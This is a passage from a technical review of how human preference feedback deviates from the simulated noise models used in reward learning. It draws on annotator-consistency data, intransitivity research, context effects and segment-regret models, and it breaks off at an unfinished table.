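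The difference affects how a method should use its queries. If every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, asking three times and taking the majority cuts the error to about 10%. Repeating the question doesn't help if the designer is choosing at random. Random choices are harmless if the two options are equally good, but they can do harm if she can't see an important difference between them.

The other assumption is that the errors are independent, so an error in the first answer doesn't change the chance of an error in the second. This fails whenever the same thing misleads a person both times. Suppose she misreads one item in ten the same way each time, and answers those items wrong 80% of the time. Agreement stays at 68%, but the error rate rises to 26%. Remembering the first answer raises agreement without making anyone more accurate.

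Other effects make people look more error-prone than they are. A participant who changed her mind over three days gave two different answers, but neither was a mistake. On the five-step scale, all 75 first answers favoured one side, and a second answer of "about the same" seems to have counted as a disagreement. Participants chose "about the same" 18% of the time in the main data. If they chose it equally often the second time, they picked a side twice in roughly 61 comparisons. The 51 agreements would then be 83% of those, which implies an error rate of 9%. The 51 agreements out of 75 are therefore compatible with error rates from about 9% to above 30%, depending on assumptions that nobody has checked.

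### Ratings of repeated and similar items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people held live conversations with language models and scored the replies on a slider from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers searched for very similar items scored by the same person and counted the scores as inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

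| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs 15 or more points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM percentages seem to conflict, presumably because a few annotators contributed many consistent pairs, which lowered the overall rate, while the typical annotator contributed only a handful. A rate based on so few pairs is a very rough measure of any one person's consistency.

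The PluriHarms figure needs even more caution because no annotator in that dataset saw the same prompt twice, so the researchers used a looser standard of similarity. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. In the three equivalent pairs, which are the better test, an annotator's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

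PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which a person scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases where these scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average difference of 35. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The cases show how large the swings can be but not how often they happen, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

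In PluriHarms, removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to judge more permissively.

At least part of this may come from how annotators use the scale. An annotator who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely be 15 points out, so she counts as very consistent and also has a high average. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore partly select for people who use only the top of the scale. The 18.6% shows that the verdicts depend heavily on whose ratings count, but not that the original verdicts were wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

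### Averaging over several people

One common response to inconsistent judgements is to collect more of them. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how much this helps. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two replies, and had 94 people rate the replies from 1 to 100. Half were assigned to text and half to a spoken version, and each person rated the replies to about 20 prompts.

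The researchers used the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the replies themselves and not from differences between raters or from noise. For a single rater it was 0.24 with text and 0.31 with audio. If r is the figure for one rater, the figure for the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The rows for three and five raters below come from this formula. The last row gives the published values, for an average of about nine raters.

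| Raters | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| about 9 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Averaging nine people's ratings is reasonable for a company that wants to know what people in general prefer. But averaging Alice's ratings with those of eight strangers would put their tastes into her reward function. The 0.24 isn't a measure of Alice's own reliability either, because differences in people's tastes and in how they use the slider also count as unreliability. Asking Alice nine times would average out some of her own noise, but no one can calculate how much from figures like these.

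Broukhim and colleagues also compared which reply won in text and in audio. Averaged over about nine raters per format, the ratings favored the same reply for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because the reliability figures apply to ratings of single replies across many prompts, and a difference between two replies to the same prompt may be much less reliable. But the format may also affect which reply people prefer. Someone judging a robot from a video has to watch it from beginning to end, which is more like listening than reading.

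Broukhim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pairs of people agreed 73–77% of the time on text summaries, 63% on whether chatbot replies were helpful and harmless, and 60% on music. They warn against comparing these percentages across studies. Putting the percentages into the conversion formula would be even worse, because that would count every difference of taste as a mistake.

### Comparisons against ratings

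Methods that learn rewards often ask for comparisons because people find it hard to give consistent scores. A test with experts supports this. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. Each expert scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared 612 pairs of those paintings on each aspect.

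The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and measured how well the experts' rankings matched using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect. When the researchers repeatedly split the five experts into two groups and correlated the groups' rankings, the correlation was 0.836 for comparisons and 0.757 for scores.

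The comparisons also took far more work, since each expert made 3,060 of them and gave only 250 scores. A painting's place in the ranking was therefore based on about 24 comparisons per aspect but only one score. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgements was equalised. Even so, the result concerns rankings built from many answers, and a designer who answers 20 queries gives too few to build much of a ranking.

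For single answers, the evidence is less favourable to comparisons. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies, both by comparing the two replies and by scoring each separately. Two students agreed 59% of the time when they compared replies, with "no preference" as a third option, and 54% of the time when the researchers inferred preferences from their scores. After correcting for chance, agreement was nearly the same for the two formats, at 0.40 and 0.38. The researchers found no evidence that comparisons were easier or less ambiguous.

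More worryingly, they found that the preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students matched each other within one format. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" in one of the formats, and outright reversals made up about 12% of cases. The pairs that caused strong disagreement overlapped by only about a quarter between the two formats. A pair's difficulty therefore depended partly on the format, whereas in the Boltzmann formula it is fixed for each pair.

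These two studies can both be right. Many comparisons may place a painting more precisely than one score on a five-point scale can, even if a single comparison is no more reliable than a single score. The second study is the bigger problem for simulations. A simulated designer uses the same true reward whether she is scoring or comparing, but the students' answers give some reason to doubt that people's preferences stay the same when the format changes.

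### Rankings of more than two items

Asking a designer to rank five reward functions yields ten pairwise comparisons from one query, but these are not ten separate answers. Ten independent comparisons allow 1,024 different patterns, of which only 120 form a consistent ranking. A ranking can produce only those 120, so its comparisons are always transitive and can't show whether the designer's choices would have been circular if she had judged each pair separately.

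A full ranking is also much harder to get entirely right. In the usual extension of the Boltzmann rule, the simulated designer picks the best option, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With five reward functions spaced 2 points apart and beta at 0.5, she picks the true best one first 64% of the time but gets the whole ranking right only 20% of the time. The program accounts for these errors, but only if the same beta holds for fourth place as for first. A person may think carefully about the top of the list and order the rest more or less arbitrarily.

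There is little direct evidence on how consistently people judge pairs, rankings and ratings, because studies often compute their rankings from the pairs. Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, had five students choose between short replies to Russian propaganda on criteria such as persuasiveness. They then ranked the replies by each student's wins and losses, and 83–89% of a student's choices agreed with that student's ranking.

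The figure is less impressive than it seems because each student saw each reply only two or three times per claim, so the ranking was based largely on the choices it was supposed to explain. Kronfeld and colleagues checked for this by randomly shuffling each student's choices 1,000 times. The real choices fitted significantly better than the shuffled ones in 34 of 45 conditions, but the researchers could not rule out random answers in the other 11. Agreement between the students' rankings was low (average W of 0.33), although data this sparse would lower W even if the students had similar tastes.

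### Choices that go in a circle

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce intransitive choices. He offered students gambles that ran from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00, with each step adding one chance in 24 and taking 25 cents off the prize. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Most of the students tended to take the bigger prize when they compared neighbours and the better odds when they compared the two ends of the series, so their choices went in a circle in the direction he had predicted. But he had selected these eight students from a larger group because they showed signs of doing this in a preliminary session, so the experiment didn't show how common such cycles were.

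A reward designer might do the same. Suppose Alice is comparing five robot routes, each a little slower than the one before but keeping a little further from people. She might ignore the small differences in distance and prefer the faster of any two consecutive routes, yet prefer the slowest route to the fastest because the difference in safety between those two is obvious.

A single cycle doesn't show that a person is breaking the Boltzmann rule, because random errors also produce cycles. With beta at 0.5 and three options worth 4, 2 and 0 points, a simulated designer's answers form a cycle 13% of the time. But under the rule, cycles are equally likely in either direction at any value of beta, because the reward differences around a cycle add up to zero. A person whose cycles mostly run one way, as those of Tversky's students did, is therefore breaking the rule.

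Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober dispute that such data reveal intransitive preferences. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), they reconsidered Tversky's results and those of more than 20 other studies. Researchers had typically looked at which option in each pair a person chose most often. Those majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never holds a cyclic preference. Suppose Alice ranks three options A > B > C on a third of occasions, B > C > A on another third, and C > A > B on the rest. Each ranking is transitive, but over time she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A.

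They therefore asked whether some mixture of transitive rankings could have produced the observed choices. For three options, this requires that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

and that the same holds when the letters are swapped round. In Alice's case the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so she passes. They found that the data from many of the studies designed to elicit intransitive choice were consistent with transitive preferences. If they are right, real intransitivity may be much rarer than Tversky's paper led people to think.

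This explanation keeps Alice's preferences transitive, but it doesn't fit the Boltzmann model. Her odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, so with a fixed reward her odds for A over C should be 4 to 1, or 80%. She actually picks A over C 33% of the time. Her preferences are consistent on each occasion, but no single reward function describes them all. A program that fits one would estimate about equal rewards for all three options. It would produce the same estimate for a designer who always preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and for one who had no preferences.

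### Robot and game behaviour

Most of the figures above concern text, and studies that ask people to repeat their preference judgements of robot or game behaviour are hard to find. Comparisons between people and scripted teachers are more common, but they measure agreement with the task's built-in reward, so they can't show how often a person would give the same answer again.

*RoboInF* (2026), a benchmark for whether robots follow instructions, tested how consistently one annotator marked 16 recordings of robots. The annotator marked them again after at least 24 hours without seeing the first set of marks. Of the 24 landmarks that the annotator identified both times, 22 were in the same video frame, and the clicks for those 22 were 1.3 pixels apart on average. The times at which the annotator judged that objects came into contact differed by about a twentieth of a second. So one careful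 person can observe a robot's movements consistently, but the test did not measure whether that person would prefer the same movement both times.

*FARPLS* (2024) is closer to the designer's task. In its first study, people compared 36 pairs of movements in which a robot picked up an object and put it down, then described in interviews what they looked for and what they found difficult. This helps explain how people compare movements, but measuring their consistency would require them to judge the same pairs again.

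In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants see a scene and choose the most suitable actions for a robot from a list. Twenty of the scenes appear twice with the same question and options, and the researchers give more weight to participants who repeat their choices. A participant who makes the same mistake every time therefore gets full weight. The task is also probably easier than comparing two long trajectories or two reward functions.

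Adding a repeat test to a study of reward designers would not take many people. If agreement is near 68%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 330 repeated queries, or 17 each from 20 designers. The estimate would be somewhat less precise if the designers differed a lot in reliability. Recording how strongly each designer preferred her first choice would also show whether agreement rises with the strength of preference, as the Boltzmann rule requires.

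## Whether human errors resemble the simulated ones

Two designers who each pick the worse option 20% of the time can lead a program to learn very different rewards. If one makes mistakes at random, further answers outweigh them, but if the other never notices whether the robot's cup is upright, she gets every comparison that depends on the cup wrong in the same way, and further answers only make the program more confident in the wrong reward.

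A Boltzmann designer's errors are random, and their rate depends only on the difference in reward. If two behaviours differ by 6 points, the designer is equally likely to pick the worse one whether they look almost identical or nothing alike. The other options in a query don't affect the odds of choosing one behaviour over another.

### Independent and shared errors

Independence matters whenever someone combines several answers. Suppose five raters are each wrong on 20% of items and the majority decides. If they err independently, the majority is wrong when at least three of them err at once, which has a probability of

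10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

or about 6%. If all five err on the same 20% of items, the majority is wrong on 20%, and the other four raters have added nothing. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which everyone misjudges the same 10% of items and errs independently on about 11% of the rest.

| | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater wrong | 20% | 20% | 20% |
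| Majority of 5 wrong | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Majority of 15 wrong | 0.4% | 10% | 20% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 82% | 100% |

Adding raters removes independent errors but not shared ones. Raters who share errors also agree more often, so high agreement can accompany a less accurate majority vote. It is hard to find measurements of how much people share errors when they compare robot or game behaviour.

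For a single designer, the corresponding question is whether her errors on different occasions are correlated. Some evidence on this comes from how people act. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a commuter with three walking routes to work. Route B is the best, but she takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given her reward still predicts route B for the fifth day, as confidently as on the first, because it treats each trip as a separate draw.

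In their alternative, the person draws a whole policy, which is a rule for how to act in every situation, and then sticks to it. The probability of a policy is proportional to

exp(beta × expected total reward of the policy)

Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but each action is now evidence about later ones. Laidlaw and Dragan also gave extra initial weight to policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. With the weighting from their experiments, and ignoring route lengths, the chance of route A would be 33% before the first day, 75% after one trip by that route and 91% after four.

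"The Boltzmann Policy Distribution" tested two models of human behavior on recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In each of three kitchen layouts, the models had to predict a player's next action from the play so far. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any layout. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other recordings of human play, although it could learn only from the current game, which lasted under three minutes. Some players repeatedly returned to the same spot and made the same inefficient move, but the Boltzmann model kept predicting a different move.

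Playing a game differs from judging behaviour, and someone who cooks inefficiently may still recognise an efficient cook. Laidlaw and Dragan left reward learning to future work, and they tested the AI partners built on their model with a simulated human. Still, if people's habits also affect their judgements, a more realistic simulation would draw the designer's blind spots once and keep them for the whole session, so a simulated Alice who overlooks maltodextrin would overlook it in all 20 queries.

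### The other options in the query

In psychology, a context effect occurs when the other options on offer change how someone chooses between two. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu et al., 2024) illustrates this with sightseeing trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London, but when the organiser adds the same London trip without the coffee, 40% choose London with coffee.

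Whatever the value of beta, adding the trip without coffee could not raise a Boltzmann chooser's share for London with coffee from 30% to 40%. Under the Boltzmann rule, a new option takes its share from the existing ones in proportion to their shares, so it can never make one of them more popular. If the trip without coffee is almost as good as the one with it, the share for London with coffee falls to about 23%. If the new trip is worthless, the share stays at 30%.

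De Peuter and colleagues tested how much this matters on four sets of human choices. People had chosen among three hotels or six alternative-fuel cars, picked the more compact of two voting districts, or ranked three rental properties by value for money. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model and four context-sensitive models to some of the choices and tested how well each model predicted the rest. Three of the context-sensitive models beat Bradley-Terry on every dataset. The fourth, which assumes that people compare only the features that vary most, did no better than Bradley-Terry. The best model cut the prediction loss relative to Bradley-Terry by about 6% for hotels, 4–5% for districts and properties, and under 2% for cars.

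These improvements are modest, and experimenters designed the hotel and property choices to provoke context effects. The district result is more relevant to reward designers because it comes from ordinary pairs, with no third option. Even in a pair, people may compare the options feature by feature, or give one feature more weight because of the values of the other features.

De Peuter and colleagues say context effects may not appear in preference queries. They seem more likely in queries with several options than in pairs. A set of five reward functions could easily include one that is slightly worse than another in every respect, like the London trip without coffee, and seeing it might draw a designer towards the better of the two.

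A shift like this can happen even when preferences are stable. In the psychological model that De Peuter and colleagues build on, people have only a rough sense of what each option is worth, but they can also compare options on single features. Someone unsure how good the London trip is can still easily see that it is better with coffee than without. That comparison is some evidence that the trip with coffee is good, so a sensible chooser raises her estimate of it. Context effects are therefore evidence against the Boltzmann rule, but not necessarily against a fixed reward.

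The researchers also replayed recorded answers from 75 people in the property study. For each person, the program used information gain to pick 25 queries from those the person had already answered. After every query, the context-sensitive models of De Peuter and colleagues predicted the remaining answers better than Bradley-Terry did. In the paper's three design case studies, such as the front structure of a car, the answers came from a simulated designer instead. The model of the designer was more realistic, but it was again the same model that the program used to interpret the answers.

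### Judging a clip by its reward or by its decisions

Many methods ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, called segments, because whole tasks take too long to watch. To apply the Boltzmann rule to segments, a researcher has to decide what a segment is worth. The usual answer is its partial return, which is the reward the agent collects during the clip:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (reward collected in 1 − reward collected in 2)))

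Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far the agent departs from good decisions. They call this the regret of the segment. It is the reward lost through the agent's decisions in the clip, which is different from the reward lost by acting on a wrongly learned reward function. When actions have predictable results,

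segment regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total still possible from the end)

and the choice rule becomes

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (segment regret of 2 − segment regret of 1)))

When luck affects the outcome, their definition uses the expected result, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Suppose a delivery van is six steps from its destination. Each step subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 point, and the task ends on arrival. The best possible total from the start is −6.

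| Two-step segment | Reward collected | Steps still needed | Segment regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| Away from it | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| Away from it, picking up two coins | 0 | 8 | 2 |

The partial-return model predicts no preference between the first two segments. With beta at 0.5, the regret model predicts a preference for the van that drives towards its destination 88% of the time. Between the first segment and the third, the partial-return model predicts a preference for the detour for coins 73% of the time, and the regret model 27%.

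In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while a second clip shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points, so the partial-return model predicts a preference for the first clip.

To compare the models on people, the researchers taught online workers the rules and scoring of a delivery game, then had each one judge 40–50 pairs of segments. After they removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The prediction loss, where lower is better, was 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the segment regret model, compared with 0.69 for guessing 50% every time. Among pairs with the same difference in reward collected, people also tended to prefer the segment that left the van better placed.

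The regret model describes these people better than partial return does, but still not very well. Its loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving a typical choice a probability of about 57%, against 54% for partial return. Both probabilities are low partly because people could answer "same", and no model can do better than a coin toss on those answers. Both models also assume Boltzmann noise and differ only in what they assume the person values, so comparing them doesn't test whether the errors are random.

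Later experiments with the same kind of game had similar results. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that the van's position at the end of a clip also swayed people who had not been trained to follow either model, although the researchers judged this by looking at plots. The ten people trained to judge by segment regret agreed with that rule more (6.3 on a seven-point scale) than another ten agreed with judging by the score so far (4.2).

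The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is one of its weaknesses. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) avoids this assumption by valuing a segment as the reward collected plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. Under this model, someone who wrongly believes that the road ahead is closed would mark down a good route every time she saw it, even though she wants the same thing as everyone else. Partial return is still the usual assumption, though, according to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a model between partial return and regret.

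If a program assumes the designer judges clips by partial return when she actually judges them by segment regret, her apparent errors will all favour clips that end in a good position. When choosing between driving towards the destination and collecting coins, she would seem to be wrong 73% of the time, and asking her again would only strengthen that impression.

The two models agree if actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same place and run until the task is over. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated users compare whole trajectories for this reason. The simulated designers in *Active Inverse Reward Design* also judged complete behaviour, so this mismatch does not affect the 2018 results.

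### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

Some researchers have tried to make simulated users less ideal. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which scripted teachers, simulated users that answer from the task's built-in reward, compare segments of behavior from simulated walking robots and robot arms. The researchers started with a perfect teacher, which always picks the segment with more reward, and changed one thing at a time.

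| Teacher | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Boltzmann rule | beta = 1 |
| Mistaken | Reverses some of the perfect teacher's answers at random | 10% of answers |
| Short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight | Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the next |
| Skipping | Discards the query if neither segment collects enough reward | A threshold |
| Undecided | Answers "equal" if the two totals are close | A threshold |

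The learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested often did badly with the random and mistaken teachers. The skipping and undecided teachers never pick a segment that is more than slightly worse than the other, and on a hard walking task they were more useful than the perfect teacher.

The mistaken teacher makes errors at the same rate however much the two rewards differ. It is as likely to reverse its answer when one robot falls over as when two robots walk almost equally well. People don't seem to err this way. In the three-day study of chatbot replies, their repeated answers agreed more often when their first preference was strong, though the sample was small.

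Only the short-sighted teacher makes errors that recur. It has no random noise, so its test-retest agreement is 100% even when it is wrong. In a 50-step segment, the first 25 steps carry only about 7% of the weight, so the teacher would give little weight to an early collision if the rest of the segment went smoothly.

Lee and colleagues assume that a person may remember the end of a clip better, but they do not measure this. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) cites psychological research on selective attention to argue that people attend only to the parts of a behaviour they need to evaluate it. If so, an early collision might be what a person remembers. The two accounts imply opposite errors on a clip with an early collision. Studies of which moments influence people when they compare robot behaviour are hard to find.

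Lindner and El-Assady's objection to B-Pref applies to the settings as well as the types of mistake, because nobody measured the 10% or the 0.9 on people. Lee and colleagues accept that each teacher may not exactly match real behaviour, and point out that other researchers can combine them. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts these teachers, using two levels of each of the five imperfections, including mistake rates of 10% and 20%.

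B-Pref is defensible as a stress test, because a method that fails when 10% of answers are wrong will probably struggle with people, whatever their errors look like. But a method that does well with all five simulated teachers could still fail with people, because the benchmark leaves out several of the errors described above. Every teacher judges by the reward collected, none consistently overlooks a particular feature, and no group of teachers shares the same mistakes.

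### The same error rate with different errors

Matching the human error rate alone would not fix this. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) kept the share of wrong answers fixed and changed which answers were wrong. Their scripted teachers compared segments from three simulated walking and running tasks. The learning method, RIME, tries to detect and filter out wrong answers. The table gives the trained agents' average reward when 30% of answers were wrong.

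| Which answers were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that the learned reward scored almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |

Each figure averages only five runs, with standard deviations of roughly 80 to 230 points, so many of these differences could be chance. The drop from 473 to 182 in HalfCheetah is much harder to attribute to chance. In Walker, both kinds of patterned error seem to have done less harm than random ones, so simulations with random errors are not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

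Errors on similar pairs can be fairly harmless, because similar movements often earn similar rewards. But two clips can look alike and still differ in something important. Li and colleagues give the example of a barely visible soccer ball. A Boltzmann designer would rarely choose the wrong clip if the rewards differed greatly, but a person could easily miss the ball.

The researchers also used a small vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, as the teacher in a pole-balancing task. It got 46% of comparisons wrong, yet the agent still learned to do fairly well, averaging −201. When the same share of errors was random, the agent failed completely and scored −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. In a harder soccer task, the model's error rate was again 46%, and the agent failed with either kind of error.

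Li and colleagues suggest that real people make errors like these, but they did not compare the simulated errors with human answers. They left user studies of how often non-experts make such errors to future work.

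## What a wrong model of the person does to the learned reward

Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely and disagree about a pair of routes. Under the first, A is better by 1 point. Under the second, B is better by 1 point. An answer of "A" multiplies the odds on the first candidate by

[1 / (1 + exp(−beta))] / [1 / (1 + exp(beta))] = exp(beta)

If the designer's beta is 1, she errs 27% of the time, and each answer should shift the odds by a factor of 2.7. A beta of 5 implies about one error in 150 answers, so a program that uses this value shifts the odds by a factor of 148. After one wrong answer, it assigns a probability of 99.3% to the wrong reward, when it should assign only 73%.

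Whatever beta the program assumes, it favours the candidate that more of the answers support, so a wrong beta changes only the program's confidence here. That confidence can affect what the robot does when the possible gain and loss differ in size. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 point under the first candidate and loses 10 under the second. If the program is 73% confident in the first candidate, the shortcut's expected value is about −2 points, and the robot avoids it. If the program is 99.3% confident, the expected value is about +0.9, and the robot takes it.

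Overconfidence also affects which queries a program chooses. The program that assumes a beta of 5 estimates that the first answer will provide 0.94 bits of information, but it actually provides 0.16. The program then estimates that asking the same kind of question again would provide only 0.04 bits, so it moves on to other questions. With the right beta, a second query would still provide 0.13 bits. A method that asks at random might return to the question and correct the mistake. This is one way an advantage over random querying in simulation could shrink or reverse with real people.

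### Random errors and recurring ones

Over several queries of this kind, the odds on a candidate are exp(beta × its lead in answers). If the designer makes independent errors on 27% of queries, the wrong candidate is ahead after 21 queries only about 1% of the time, so even the overconfident program almost always recovers. But if the designer overlooks the feature that separates the two routes and so gets 80% of these queries wrong, the wrong candidate will usually be ahead.

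| Answers | Wrong answers | Belief in true reward, beta = 1 | Belief in true reward, beta = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 16 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

In the last two rows, further queries raise the probability that the program assigns to the wrong reward, and a beta of 1 only delays this. A single beta fitted to all of her answers delays it further. If half of her queries are of the neglected kind, and she gets 20% of those and 95% of the others right, she is right 57.5% of the time overall, which corresponds to a beta of about 0.3. With that beta, after ten queries of the neglected kind with eight wrong answers, the program still gives the true reward a 14% chance, compared with 0.2% at a beta of 1.

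Even a small error can cause this if it recurs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases that depend on the rater's condition, and gives the example of a shift in preference from 50% to 53%. If the two options are really equal, a Bradley-Terry model turns that shift into a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. With about 1,100 answers, the false preference would pass an ordinary significance test. The 3-point shift is illustrative rather than measured, but the arithmetic applies to any bias with a consistent direction.

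Current methods still assume independence. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) infers rewards from demonstrations, in which a person performs the task herself, and treats her actions as independent once the values of the available actions are known. The method is designed to estimate how uncertain a program should be about the reward, and a habit the person repeats would make it underestimate that uncertainty.

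### Fitting beta to people

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much a wrong beta matters. An agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, and the reward assigned points to each colour. A program learned the reward from a simulated person's comparisons, demonstrations, or decisions about when to stop the agent. It set beta to a default of 1, the simulated person's true value, or a fitted value. To fit beta, the researchers gave the simulated person four known rewards, with five queries for each, and found the value that made the answers most likely.

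When the simulated people were much noisier than the default beta implied, using the default led to clearly higher regret, while a fitted beta did about as well as the true one. Assuming too low a beta, and so too much noise, raised regret only a little. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by proving that after a wrong answer, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. They recommend erring on the low side.

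Ghosal and colleagues also claim that if the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones, whatever beta the program assumes. This seems too strong. Suppose the true reward puts A ahead of B by 1 point, and the designer picks A. At any finite beta, a candidate reward that puts A ahead by 3 points fits her answer better. In their appendix, assuming too low a beta left the learned values further from the true ones, though regret hardly changed.

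Fitting beta also helped with some simulated biases. Myopic people gave too little weight to later rewards, and people with an "extremal" bias cared mostly about the most intense moment. When the simulated people had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with a fitted beta and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases, where 0 matches the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures may not differ. Fitting did not help with optimistic people, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. When the optimism was strong, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally badly. Fitting also fell short with extreme myopia, where every candidate explained the behaviour about equally well, so predicting a person's behaviour well does not guarantee learning the right reward.

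Seven people then took part in a user study. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which were shown on screen as points per colour. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by having the agent move six steps a second and keep going in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. For comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

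The researchers fitted beta to each person's data for four rewards and used that value to infer the fifth, which gave 35 trials. The fitted beta worked better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and the evidence was stronger when the program could choose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). For comparisons alone, the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.34), because people made few mistakes.

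This is one of the few tests of a fitted beta on real people, but its 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Participants also knew the reward and could add up the points, which made the comparisons closer to arithmetic than to reward design. The study didn't test whether choosing queries with the default beta still beats choosing them at random, which someone relying on a simulated advantage would need to know.

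Ghosal and colleagues used simulations to separate beta's effect on choosing queries from its effect on interpreting answers. The correct beta mattered most for choosing queries when comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations but the program assumed they were equally reliable. It mattered most for interpreting answers when demonstrations were the most reliable type of feedback and the program overestimated the reliability of every type.

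More elaborate fitting has its own difficulties. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates both the reward and a reliability that varies from case to case. To tell the two apart, it has to fix part of the reliability formula in advance. The fitting problem is also not convex in general, so a search can stop at a solution that isn't the best. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further by changing beta for each comparison.

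### Irrational behaviour that helps

A biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one if the program knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows this with a simulated driver who has one of four possible rewards. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars under all four rewards. One who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same unless she values speed highly, in which case she leaves the road to overtake. A program that knows how far ahead she plans can therefore tell from her driving whether she values speed highly.

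The researchers measured inference by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the program assigns to the true reward. Assigning equal probability to four possible rewards gives a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss |
|---|---|
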